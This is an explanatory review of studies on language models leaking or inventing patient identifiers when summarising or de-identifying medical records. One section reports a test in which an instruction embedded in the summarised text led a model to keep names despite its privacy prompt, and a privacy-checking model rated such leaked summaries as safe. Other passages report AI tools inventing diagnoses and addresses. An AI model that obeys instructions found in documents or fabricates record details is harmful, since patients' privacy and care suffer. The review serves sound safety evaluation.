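Step-by-step prompting also had mixed effects. Compared with the simple instruction, it raised the PTR of four models on hospital notes and lowered that of five on refugee cases. On hospital notes, it produced Llama-3.3 70B's lowest PTR, 2.7%, and Qwen2.5 7B's highest, 35.0%. The increases may occur because the model's answers name the people and places in the document, so the second prompt contains these identifiers twice, once in the document and once in a short list.

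### Fine-tuning

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned the four Llama and Qwen models by training them further on documents with an inserted identity, each paired with an anonymised summary. They trained separate versions for hospital notes and refugee cases, using samples of 3,436 and 1,184 documents respectively.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated leaks in summaries of refugee cases. With the simple instruction, Llama-3.1 8B's PTR fell from 21.7% to 0.2%, and fewer than 1% of its summaries leaked anything. The LDRs of the other three models fell to between 0.7% and 6.6%. Length may explain part of the drop. The reference summaries for refugee cases average only 20 words, compared with 375 for hospital notes, and summaries that short have little room for details such as a birthplace.

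On hospital notes, fine-tuning with the same instruction made two of the three models in the table worse. Llama-3.1 8B's PTR rose from 17.6% to 25.7% and Qwen2.5 14B's from 6.7% to 18.5%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell slightly. The training summaries, which came from MIMIC, may be the cause. The paper's sample begins "Mr. ___ was admitted to ___", with the name blanked out but the title left in. A model trained on such sentences learns to state the patient's gender, which the study counts as a leak.

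The one strong result in the table for hospital notes is for fine-tuned models that also worked step by step. Only 11% to 30% of their summaries leaked identifiers. The claim that fine-tuning protects medical records depends heavily on these figures, but they are probably in the wrong table.

An LDR is a whole number of summaries divided by the number tested. GPT-4o's results fit totals of 726 hospital notes and 152 refugee cases. The three low figures in the hospital table are 11.18%, 29.61% and 10.53%, which are 17, 45 and 16 out of 152. The corresponding figures in the refugee table are 96.83%, 98.90% and 95.87%, which are impossible with 152 cases but match 703, 718 and 696 out of 726. If someone swapped these rows by mistake, then with every prompt, fine-tuning worked on refugee cases but left the models leaking in at least 88% of hospital summaries.

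Other fine-tuned results also look doubtful. For the two methods that anonymise in a separate step, all four of Qwen2.5 14B's hospital figures are exactly 2.00 points below those of the 7B model. The fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B has no hospital row, although Hughes and colleagues chose that model for their human check. They have published their code and data, so another team could rerun the tests.

### Which identifiers get through

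Two doctors each wrote private summaries of 37 hospital notes and checked each other's summaries for leaked identifiers. They also marked the identifiers in the original notes. The table gives the percentage of each type of identifier that reappeared in the summaries.

| | Gender | Location | Name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
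| DeepSeek-Chat | 16.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 26.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Gender leaked mostly through pronouns. A writer who may not use "she" has to keep repeating "the patient" or restructure the sentence, and even the doctors made mistakes. The doctors' caution did not make their summaries less useful by the study's measure of quality, which was how much their wording overlapped with reference summaries. They scored higher than all six models, although overlap is only a rough guide to quality.

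GPT-4o repeated 12% of locations, compared with 1% for each of the other two models. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule restricts towns but not sex, so a hospital preparing records for release under that rule would have more reason to worry about GPT-4o than about DeepSeek-Chat. Hughes and colleagues rank GPT-4o closest to the doctors, which is right if all types of identifier matter equally.

The paper's text misdescribes these results in the same ways in the preprint and the published version. It lists GPT-4o among the models prone to leaking names, but the table gives it zero. It also attributes GPT-4o's 12% leakage of locations to Llama, and gives Llama a 4% rate for ages, a category the table doesn't include. The 12% for GPT-4o is probably correct because another sentence in the text repeats it, but nothing similar confirms the model's zero for names.

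The zeros also come from a small sample. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 4% even with no leaks in 74 summaries. The paper reports zero leakage of race for everyone, but GPT-4o's prompt for labelling leaks had no label for race.

Some of the leaks people marked are matters of judgement. DeepSeek-Chat replaced an exact age with "an elderly patient", which the paper treats as a sensible way to hide it. In another summary, the model described a retired engineer who lived with a spouse, and gave the illnesses of both parents. One annotator thought the parents' illnesses could help someone identify the family, but not all the annotators agreed that such details were leaks.

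### Listing what was removed

DeepSeek-Chat removed personally identifiable information (PII) from one refugee case, but also listed what it had removed: "Removed PII: [AGE]: 94 years old [PATIENT]: Annette". Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the model explaining its reasoning. People who edit documents often attach a note of their changes, and a model that has learned from such notes may add one when asked to anonymise a text.

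Someone reading the output on a screen can delete the note, but a program that saves everything the model writes will store it as part of the summary. The note puts the name and age side by side and labels them clearly, which is worse than a stray name in the middle of a paragraph. The step-by-step method carries a similar risk if someone saves the model's answers to the questions along with the summary, because those answers may list the details that the summary should omit.

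### Can the automatic count be trusted?

In this experiment, GPT-4o inserted the identifiers into the documents, checked the summaries for them, and was also one of the six models tested. A model that doesn't recognise a ward name as a location will leave it in its own summary and then fail to mark it as a leak. This may have made GPT-4o look safer than it was, although DeepSeek-Chat still did better on most measures.

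The inserted identifiers are also a problem, because the profiles did not list all of them. Each fictitious profile described one person, but an average MIMIC note has more than 60 blanks, many of which stand for hospital dates and staff. GPT-4o had to make up whatever the profile didn't supply. The profiles did include the patients' names, so a plain text search would have counted most leaks of those names without a judge.

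The reported PTRs may be too low. The paper gives a maximum sequence length of 1,024 tokens for every model, while the average hospital note has 1,778 words. If this limit applied to the input, the models received only part of a typical note, but the PTRs were still calculated as a share of all its identifying words.

Hughes and colleagues also had people check summaries by DeepSeek-Chat and the fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, which they had picked as the most private of the commercial and fine-tuned models. Two annotators read both models' summaries of 100 documents without knowing which model had written which, and a third settled disagreements. Five of Llama's summaries contained an identifier from the source, and none of DeepSeek's did. Llama's result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

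The annotators recorded far fewer leaks than the automatic search did. DeepSeek-Chat's lowest LDR in GPT-4o's search was 21%, so about 21 of its 100 summaries should have contained a leak, but the annotators recorded none. False alarms by GPT-4o may have inflated the LDR. The annotators may also have missed pronouns, although their instructions mentioned gender.

The human result is also inconsistent. The paper's examples of leaks marked by annotators include several from DeepSeek-Chat, such as the list with Annette's name. If those examples come from the same 100 documents, the count of zero is wrong. The human check and the comparison with doctors both suggest that names leak at rates in the low single figures, but the study leaves the rate for any hint of age or sex very uncertain.

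### Names that look like something else

An average leak rate hides differences between patients because models recognise some names more easily than others. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, company, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples include "Canad" (Canada) and "Adomite" (the mineral adamite). They put the names into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing, then asked 12 models to list the personal details.

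Eleven of the 12 models found at least 96% of a comparison set of 200 common American first names. On the ambiguous names, recall ranged from 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 3.1 8B, which also raised the most false alarms. GPT-5, from 2025, found 72% overall but only 12% of the names that resemble minerals. The texts are also hard for people, as 204 surveyed volunteers recognised about two thirds of a selection of names that models often miss. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, tested after the paper was accepted, found 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names, so newer models have closed much of the gap.

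Pham and colleagues also tested summaries. They used the prompt from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. The prompt tells Claude to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. In each test conversation, the user asked for a paraphrase of one of the ambiguous texts, and in half of them the user also asked for the name to stay "intact, even if it looks like a typo". This request applied only to the paraphrase, but a model can confuse instructions in the text it is summarising with its own. The table shows how often summaries by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, contained the name.

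| Type of name | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a mineral | 11.3% | 35.4% |
| Resembles a place | 7.2% | 29.8% |
| Resembles a bacterium | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| Resembles a company | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Resembles a syndrome | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Common first name | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Without the request, ambiguous names leaked less often on average than common ones (3.9% compared with 7.6%). Most of the common names that leaked were also place names, such as Austin and Virginia. With the request, the average rose to 18.2% for ambiguous names and did not change for common ones. Leaks therefore increased only when an ambiguous name was combined with the stray instruction.

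Names that resemble companies almost never leaked, although models often misclassify them as companies. This may be because Clio bans proper nouns, so a model that misclassifies "Versache" as the fashion house will still leave it out. A model that classifies "Adomite" as a mineral may keep it, because minerals are ordinary nouns. This doesn't explain why place-like names leaked, since places are also proper nouns.

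Hospital notes can contain stray instructions of this kind, as a receptionist might write, "Surname is Jonesi, please do not correct." But a note usually also gives a title, date of birth or next of kin, which shows that Jonesi is a person. Pham and colleagues deliberately left such clues out of their texts, so the 18% rate indicates a risk for particular patients but is not an estimate for hospital records in general.

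A second model did not reliably catch these leaks. Clio has Claude rate a text's privacy from 1 (identifiable) to 5 (not identifiable) and discards anything below 3. Clio applies this check to descriptions of groups of conversations, but Pham and colleagues applied it to the individual summaries that had leaked a name despite the instruction to leave it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave summaries with common names an average of 1.4 and those with mineral-like names an average of 3.4, which is high enough to pass.

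### Newer models on a related task

Guan and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026, but on a different task, answering medical questions. They had one model plant sensitive facts in published case reports. A second model then wrote a clinical question, for instance about discharge plans, that was easier to answer well with a planted fact. Mentioning the fact could therefore improve the tested model's answer, whereas giving Ms Calloway's surname would not improve a summary of her asthma.

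The planted facts covered stigmatised behaviour, mental health, social circumstances and indirect identifiers. The table shows results on 738 questions, without and with an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Answers revealing any planted fact | Indirect identifiers revealed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70% → 55% | 38% → 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% → 61% | 36% → 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% → 93% | 77% → 19% |
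| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 80% | 74% → 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 86% → 86% | 34% → 27% |

These figures come from the RoBERTa judge, which overcounts leaks for most models, so the change within each model is more informative than its absolute leak rate. For most of the models, the instruction greatly reduced indirect identifiers but had much less effect on other facts. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, still revealed 97% of the facts about mental health. Models told to protect privacy seem to remove mainly details that resemble identifiers, although a rare illness or an unusual home can identify a patient just as well.

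On this task, fine-tuning also cut the share of the older Llama3-70B's answers that revealed a fact from 86% to 56%, and made the answers slightly more useful. This is better evidence that fine-tuning can work on medical text than the doubtful hospital figures from Hughes and colleagues, although the task is different.

Limiting the length of the answer brought the largest improvement. GPT-5-nano with the privacy instruction revealed a fact in 55% of its answers, and in 15% when Guan and colleagues also limited it to 100 words. Its usefulness, which GPT-5-mini scored out of five, fell only from 4.88 to 4.53. The judge misses more leaks in long answers than in short ones, so the real reduction may be larger.

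## How often do models add names, dates and places that the document does not contain?

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. When he requested his medical records, he found an entry from around the time of a hospital visit for severe tonsillitis that was marked "generated by Annie AI" (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*). Annie is a tool made by Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices.

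The entry described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and did not mention tonsillitis. It also added type 2 diabetes and listed several drugs with their doses. It gave the address of the document that Annie was apparently summarising as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City, with a fictitious postcode.

Staff have to review each of Annie's summaries before filing it. Matthew Noble, who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the reviewer had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but became distracted and saved the original version. He called this a one-off human error. Another NHS worker said such errors were "fairly inevitable" if the software produced completely inaccurate summaries. The worker's view seems fairer, because the reviewer made the error only after the tool had supplied an entire false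 medical history.

The address did no harm by itself, because the screening invitation apparently resulted from the false diagnosis. But it made the entry harder to trace, because Health Hospital does not exist and nobody can ask it for the original letter. It was also the easiest error to detect automatically, since a program could have checked the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals.

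Few researchers have counted how often models add identifiers that the document does not contain. Hughes and colleagues found added identifiers in about 7% of the summaries from each of two 2024 models. Hegselmann and colleagues found 19 unsupported locations, names and times in 100 summaries by models from 2023, but many of these may not have been personal identifiers.

### Seven summaries in every hundred

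In the human check by Hughes and colleagues, annotators looked for leaks in summaries by DeepSeek-Chat and the fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, and also recorded personal details that the source lacked. They found such details for 13 of the 100 documents. Each model added an identifier in seven of its summaries, and both did so for one document.

Fourteen summaries contained added identifiers, compared with five that contained copied ones. DeepSeek-Chat copied none but added new ones as often as Llama did. The paper hardly discusses the added identifiers, perhaps because its subject is privacy, but their frequency may be the study's most important result for a hospital that wants accurate summaries.

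The number is also uncertain. Seven cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. The four figures in that row of the paper's table (6, 6, 1 and 85) add up to 98, so two documents are missing. Even if both belonged with the 13, the total would rise only to 15. A bigger problem is that the table does not list the types of details added. Some of the 14 summaries may contain a false name, while others may contain an age that the model correctly worked out from a birth date.

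The unexplained hospital record that the fine-tuned Llama produced was a header for someone called Ethan Fraser, a much worse error than a stray date. MIMIC discharge notes open with a similar header in which the name, unit number and dates are blank, but the training notes had fictitious identities in them. A model trained on thousands of completed headers could learn the layout and fill it with a new name, though it may instead have reproduced a real record. In either case, a clinic that files documents by the name at the top could put the summary in the wrong person's record.

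### Locations, names and times in patient summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues provide the most detailed count of errors by type. Two medical students labelled the errors in patient summaries written by doctors and by two models from 2023, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 summaries written by doctors, and gave GPT-4 either five such summaries as examples or none. "Cleaned" means the team had first removed unsupported facts from the doctors' summaries.

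| Writer | Summaries | All errors | Locations | Names | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 286 | 29 | 18 | 35 |
| All models together | 100 | 114 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 2, original training summaries | 20 | 52 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 2, cleaned training summaries | 20 | 31 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, five original examples | 20 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
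| GPT-4, no examples | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 2 wrote 15 of the models' 19 unsupported locations, names and times, although its summaries were much shorter than GPT-4's (about 97 words compared with 151 to 165). GPT-4 wrote none when it was given no examples, though in only 20 summaries.

Many of the 19 may not be personal identifiers. In the students' instructions, "location" covers parts of the body as well as places. If a summary mentions a possible clot in the right leg and the source does not specify which leg, "right" is an unsupported location. So is "Acute Surgery Service" if the source does not say where the hospital admitted the patient. The examples of a "name" are a hospital's interventional pulmonary service and an assisted living home called Gold Housing. "Time" includes durations, such as keeping an arm in a sling for the next six weeks. None of these examples names a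 person, and only Gold Housing would help anyone find the patient.

The three labels also don't cover some identifiers. An invented age would count as an unsupported number, and a date that conflicts with the source as a contradicted fact. A phrase that mixes several kinds of error is labelled "word", the most common type in the model-written summaries, with 44 cases. The true number of added identifiers could therefore be lower or higher than 19.

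A researcher with access to MIMIC could answer this question quickly. *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes the exact words of every labelled error, its type and the model that wrote it. The researcher would need to read only the 114 errors in the model-written summaries.

The students did not find all the same errors. Before they discussed their labels, both had marked only 67 of the final 114, and they had given the same type to only 43 of those. Statisticians can use such an overlap to estimate how many errors both readers missed. If the first reader finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and both find *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

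*a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Here the first student found 80 of the final errors and the second found 101, so the estimate is 80 × 101 ÷ 67, or about 121. This suggests that both students missed roughly seven more errors. The formula assumes that the two readers miss errors independently, but a subtle error is hard for anyone to spot, so the real number is probably higher.

### Why the doctors' count is higher

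The doctors' summaries contain 82 unsupported locations, names and times, more than four times as many as the models'. This does not show that doctors invent more, because the students treated one section of the hospital's notes, the "Brief Hospital Course", as the only source. That section averages 552 words, about a quarter of the length of all the notes that precede a patient summary. A doctor who writes "see Dr ___ in two weeks" may have taken the appointment from another section.

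Hegselmann and colleagues point out that such facts are common in practice and usually aren't errors. The doctor may have taken a fact from elsewhere in the record, known something that nobody wrote down, or heard of a change shortly before the patient went home. The models had only the one section, so when a model names a follow-up clinic that the section doesn't mention, the name is a guess even if it is right.

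The measured rate of unsupported identifiers depends on what the researchers count as the source. A hospital that gives a model one section of a record but checks the summary against the whole record will count fewer errors than the students did, because some of the model's guesses will match facts elsewhere in the record by luck.

### Blanks and templates

Three specific causes could plausibly explain why a model adds a name to one summary and not to the next, though there is little evidence for each. Word probability alone can't explain the difference, because a model chooses every word that way.

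The simplest explanation is that the model fills in details missing from the source. The made-up age that Das and colleagues found fits this well. The hospital report begins "year old male", without the number, and Qwen2.5 supplied 45. The header for Ethan Fraser may have a similar cause, since a header has fields to fill in.

Das and colleagues counted unsupported facts in 100 summaries from each of seven small open models. The totals ranged from 46 for DeepSeek-v2 to 150 for Microsoft's Phi3, with 92 for Qwen2.5. The study doesn't separate invented ages, names or dates from invented diagnoses and treatments, so it doesn't show how often models add identifying details.

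Data from Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that models fill only a small share of blanks. The source section of each note contains 11.5 blanks on average, and five versions of the models each summarised 20 sections, so there were about 1,150 blanks to fill. The summaries contained 22 unsupported locations, names, times and numbers. Even if all of these were filled blanks, the models filled only about 2%. This figure is rough because the average comes from the whole collection, and the team chose shorter sections for the students to read. A short summary also leaves out most of the sentences that contain blanks.

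The form of the summary probably helped too. The instructions required each one to begin "You were admitted", and a text that addresses the patient as "you" can leave out the name and age. In a constructed example in the paper, the source begins "Mrs. ___ is a ___ female", and none of the five summaries fills in either blank. A referral letter from one doctor to another would normally need both details, so models might fill in more blanks there. Addressing the patient does not always prevent additions, however. When Das and colleagues used almost the same instructions, Qwen2.5 wrote, "You were admitted as a 45-year-old male".

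Blanks can also keep a model from inventing details, if it learns to write blanks itself. Hegselmann and colleagues trained an older model, LED, on tens of thousands of MIMIC summaries in which the dates were blank. One sample output included an instruction to keep taking antibiotics "through ____". A model trained on a hospital's intact records would have learned to write a date there, and might make one up if the source had none. Experiments on MIMIC could therefore understate how often models trained on intact records invent dates, even though the blanks make other models more likely to invent them.

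### Doctors' summaries as training examples

A second possible cause is training on doctors' summaries that contain facts missing from the paired notes. To test this, Hegselmann and colleagues removed each of the 286 unsupported facts from the 100 summaries by doctors, or replaced it with something useful from the source. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones, and had both summarise the same 20 new cases.

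Training on cleaned summaries reduced Llama 2's errors from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. Its summaries stayed about the same length and left out about as many key facts, so the model did not simply write less. In one example from the paper, the source mentions a suggestion to increase the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, but gives no dose. The model trained on the original summaries told the patient to take 1,000 mg twice a day, while the one trained on cleaned summaries told her to ask her doctor about adjusting her diabetes drugs.

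Most of the improvement was in medical facts. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to seven and medications from nine to one, which accounts for 17 of the net drop of 21 errors. Names fell from three to one, locations rose from four to five, and times stayed at one, so their combined total fell only from eight to seven. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that cleaner training data stops a model from adding identifiers.

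The numbers may be too small to show an effect. The training summaries also contain hardly any real names or dates, because MIMIC replaces them with blanks, so the original versions gave the model little chance to learn to add them. And a "location" such as the right leg could be an ordinary guess unrelated to the training summaries.

Even the overall reduction is less certain than the paper's wording suggests. The number of errors varied widely between summaries, with standard deviations of 2.39 and 1.99. If the summaries are treated as two separate samples of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about −0.4 to 2.5 errors per summary, which includes zero. Both models summarised the same 20 cases, so a paired comparison might give a narrower interval.

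GPT-4 made 0.70 errors per summary with the original five examples, 0.40 with the cleaned ones, and 0.45 with no examples. The summaries written without examples omitted the fewest key facts. Cleaning took each student 30 hours of labelling the doctors' summaries and another six of settling disagreements. A hospital with a capable model may do just as well by describing the summary it wants instead of supplying real examples.

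### Details carried over from other text

The third possible cause is that the model copies a detail from something other than the source document. The software often sends the model other text along with the document, such as instructions, example summaries, earlier messages in the same conversation or pages that someone attached by mistake. If any of this text contains another patient's name, that name can end up in the summary.

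A check against the source document alone would count that name as unsupported, as if the model had invented it. An invented name exposes nobody, but one carried over from other text may reveal a real patient's details to a stranger. To tell them apart, someone has to search everything the software sent to the model, which is possible only if the software keeps a log.

With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 added three locations and one name in 40 summaries. With no examples, it added none in 20. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two prompts, because chance could easily produce the same result. If one summary in ten contained such an error with either prompt, a set of 20 summaries would still have no errors about 12% of the time.

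GPT-4 might also add places without copying them from the examples, by imitating the doctors' habit of mentioning departments. Searching the five examples for each added place would help to distinguish copying from imitation, but Hegselmann and colleagues do not report such a search. Their experiment also could not show a person's name passing from one record to another, because the names in the MIMIC examples were already blank.

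The London case may be carry-over, but the cause is unknown, and Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. "456 Care Road, Health City" resembles the filler text that a programmer might put in a sample letter. If Annie's instructions contained such a sample and the real letter was missing or unreadable, the model may have summarised the sample. The model could also have received no usable text and invented a typical letter. A mix-up with another patient's letter seems less likely, because that letter would presumably have had a real hospital's address.

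Each explanation would need a different remedy. Anima could remove the sample if the model had summarised one, or block summaries of empty documents if the model had received no text. A mix-up between patients would be the most serious, because one person's diagnoses would have entered another person's record, and the company would have to find out how many other patients were affected.

### Note-taking tools and newer models

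AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, produce far more clinical text than these experiments did. Studies of AI scribes generally count clinical errors and do not report names, dates and places separately.

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of the larger recent tests, an August 2026 preprint by Sebastian Fox and three co-authors, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A word-by-word comparison with the transcript would miss this error because the thumb splint appears in both. A scribe could make the same mistake with an appointment if a doctor said Tuesday and then changed it to Thursday.

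Another preprint from August 2026, by Bodanki and colleagues, examined a generative tool built into a hospital's record system. The 12% figure in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers invented clinical details in general, so it can't be used as a rate for identifiers. If identifiers made up a similar share of errors to that in the 2024 study, where locations, names and times accounted for 19 of the models' 114 errors, their rate would be about 2%. But that share came from older models writing a different kind of text, so the true rate could be well above or below 2%.

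*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors in model-written consultation notes by type and potential harm. A fabricated urgent referral counts as a major error, while a diagnosis that fits the conversation but that the doctor never stated counts as a minor one. This is a sensible way to set priorities for patient safety, but it doesn't measure how many notes contain a false name. A wrong next of kin might be classed as minor even though it could stop the hospital from reaching the right person.

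Scribes can also make errors that text summarisers can't, because they first have to transcribe speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports findings by Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients, that these tools write down the wrong drugs and diagnoses. Twenty-seven such tools are in use. Errors are probably at least as likely in surnames and street names, because a speech recogniser can check an unclear drug name against a list of drugs and the patient's illness, but the illness doesn't help it tell "Calloway" from "Galloway". A clinic can avoid most of this risk by taking the patient's name, date of birth and address from its own database instead of from the recording.

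The counts are missing partly because hospitals have been measuring other things. Yesil Science's *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (2026) describes a major review which found that health systems recorded doctors' satisfaction with their scribes but neglected patient safety. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy because a doctor who doesn't notice a false date has no reason to be dissatisfied.

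There seems to be no published count of invented names, dates and places, separate from other summary errors, for models released in 2026. Current models probably add fewer than the models described here, because GPT-4 was already far better than Llama 2 on the same 20 cases and models have improved greatly since 2023. But DeepSeek-Chat and Llama-3.3 70B, both more than a year newer than GPT-4, each still added identifiers in about 7% of summaries.

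According to the doctors' magazine Pulse, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices has warned practices that AI tools can invent facts when they transcribe or summarise appointments, and wants doctors to report suspected inaccuracies through its Yellow Card scheme. These reports could reveal more cases like the London one and might show which products cause them. They can't show how often the tools invent facts, because doctors can report only the errors they notice and nobody reports the correct summaries.

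## What goes wrong when a model rewrites a record to remove its identifiers?

A hospital that shares records with researchers usually wants to remove only the identifiers. This should be easier than summarising, because every other word can stay the same, but a model that rewrites the whole record can change any of those words. In tests from 2024, one small model added medical history and follow-up plans to patients' records, and others deleted diagnoses.

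Newer tools use a model only to find the identifiers, and ordinary code replaces them. The model then can't add text to the record, but it can still miss a name or mark a drug dose for removal.

### Rewriting and marking

Suppose the hospital wants to de-identify this sentence:

> Ms Calloway came to clinic on 4 March with three weeks of wheezing at night.

In *rewriting*, the model produces the whole record again:

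1. The software sends the model the record, with an instruction to copy it and replace each identifier with a label.
2. The model writes a new text, one token at a time: "Ms [NAME] came to clinic on [DATE] with three weeks of wheezing at night."
3. The software saves this text as the de-identified record.

The model has to write out "three weeks of wheezing at night" again, with no guarantee that it will copy the phrase exactly. It could write "two weeks", leave out "at night" or add a sentence about an inhaler.

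In *marking*, the model only lists what should go:

1. The software sends the model the record, with an instruction to list the identifiers.
2. The model returns two items, "Calloway" (a name) and "4 March" (a date).
3. Ordinary code finds these items in the record and replaces each with a label.

The result is the same sentence, but the medical words come straight from the original. If the model lists a Dr Okafor who isn't in the record, the code finds no match and changes nothing. Some marking tools use a smaller neural network that labels each word in place, so they can't list a name that isn't in the record.

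Marking can still damage a record. In *Anonymizing medical documents with local, privacy preserving large language models*, Wiest, Leßmann and colleagues (2024) describe an early tool that blacks out every exact match for each item the model lists. With Meta's Llama 3 70B, it missed no identifiers in 81 of 100 letters from a hospital in Dresden, but about a quarter of the characters it blacked out were not identifiers. The team warns that house numbers can cause such errors. If the model lists the house number "12", the code may also black out a laboratory result of 12. An invented item can do the same damage if it matches something in the record.

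### The Oxford comparison

Kuo and colleagues compared four dedicated de-identification tools with five general language models on their 3,650 records, which were reports on scans, X-rays and tissue samples from Oxford's hospitals. Two clinicians marked the identifiers in each record. The language models rewrote the records using a prompt that ended with an instruction not to output any additional text. The team also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, from none to ten.

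The table shows results for the language models with ten examples, except for Llama 3, which did best with five.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician, checked against another | 98.6% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned on Oxford records | 85.0% | 97.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
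| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 90.4% | 29.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 90.5% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

Azure's service came closest to the clinicians. Microsoft provided it for free and a Microsoft grant paid for the computing, but the company had no say in the study's design or analysis. The tests ran between April and June 2024 on language models far weaker than current ones, so the ranking is a poor guide to which product to buy now, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

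The small models found most identifiers because they removed so much text. The team read the output of Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 and found that the models had deleted diagnoses and symptoms. GPT-3.5 also removed too much when given few or no examples. Its F1 score rose from 53% with no examples to 83% with ten, almost entirely because it removed fewer ordinary words.

The lowest precision figures probably overstate this problem. If Gemma's 2.1% precision were based only on removed words, it would have removed about 750,000 words from records that contain 479,760. The count must include something else, perhaps words that Gemma added or that the scoring program failed to line up with the original.

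Llama's figures are also inconsistent. Its recall and precision give an F1 of 14%, not the reported 19.8%, and they imply that it removed nearly half of all words. But its output differed from the originals by an average of 71 characters per record, almost the same as the clinicians' 67.

Results also depended on the type of document. GPT-4's F1 was 94.9% on general tissue reports, which follow a template, but 67.2% on X-ray reports about bones and joints. Kuo and colleagues point out that the X-ray reports are free text and contain unusual terms, such as fractures named after people. A model may mistake "Colles" in "Colles fracture" for a doctor's surname.

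Adapting a tool to one hospital can also make it miss identifiers it used to find. AnonCAT originally found only 24% of phone numbers because it didn't recognise Oxford's internal extensions. After fine-tuning on 365 records, it found 99% of phone numbers, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. A hospital that rechecked only phone numbers would have missed this drop.

### What the small models added

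Kuo and colleagues defined a hallucination as any output text that wasn't in the original. They read 50 outputs from each model at each number of examples, and all of Gemma's contained hallucinations. Gemma translated passages into other languages and added medical history, such as "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back". It made up plans, including "she'll have an appointment to see her Dr tomorrow".

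The additions by Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 were less harmful. With up to five examples, these models sometimes explained what they had done or produced long runs of punctuation, but the team saw neither problem with ten examples. The team found no additions by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the dedicated tools, but finding none in 50 outputs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

The inventions that the paper quotes are all false statements about a patient's health or care, not identifiers. The only dates in them are "one month back" and "tomorrow". The study did not count added names, dates or places separately, so it can't show how often rewriting produces an invented identifier.

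Digital Health's *LLMs hallucinate when removing patient info from EPR, finds study* (2025) attributes the errors to smaller models and mentions "fabricated medical details". Its headline alone, however, could suggest that all language models make up patients' details.

In a de-identified record meant for research, an invented injury can do more harm than an invented name. A false name rarely affects the results, but researchers studying fractures might count the invented injury as real.

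### Fine-tuned models in Bordeaux

Dorémus, Russon and colleagues had more success with rewriting in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (2025). They worked with short notes that nurses wrote as patients arrived at Bordeaux University Hospital's emergency department. Prompting alone gave no useful results, so they fine-tuned three models on 6,097 notes. The best was Mistral 7B, a 2023 model small enough to run on a personal computer with a good graphics card.

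The model learned to copy each note with "[XXXXX]" in place of every identifier. If it found no identifier, it wrote only "ANONYMOUS", so the hospital can keep the original note and avoid any risk of copying errors. Only 935 of the 3,000 test notes contained an identifier, so most needed no rewriting.

Mistral removed 96% of the identifiers and fully cleaned 93% of the 935 notes. Most of the other 63 still named a town, hospital or other institution. Mistral had wrongly answered "ANONYMOUS" for 29 of them, so the shortcut of releasing such notes unchanged would leave all their identifiers in.

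Four notes still contained a name, one belonging to a patient and three to doctors. The 3,000 notes had contained only 555 names, so at least one name in about 140 was missed. The paper calculates the rate over all 3,000 notes instead, which makes it look very low.

A rewriting model can alter the rest of the note, so Dorémus and colleagues checked for this with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences. The score stayed above 0.986 out of 1 in the later stages of training, and they concluded that the text had not changed significantly.

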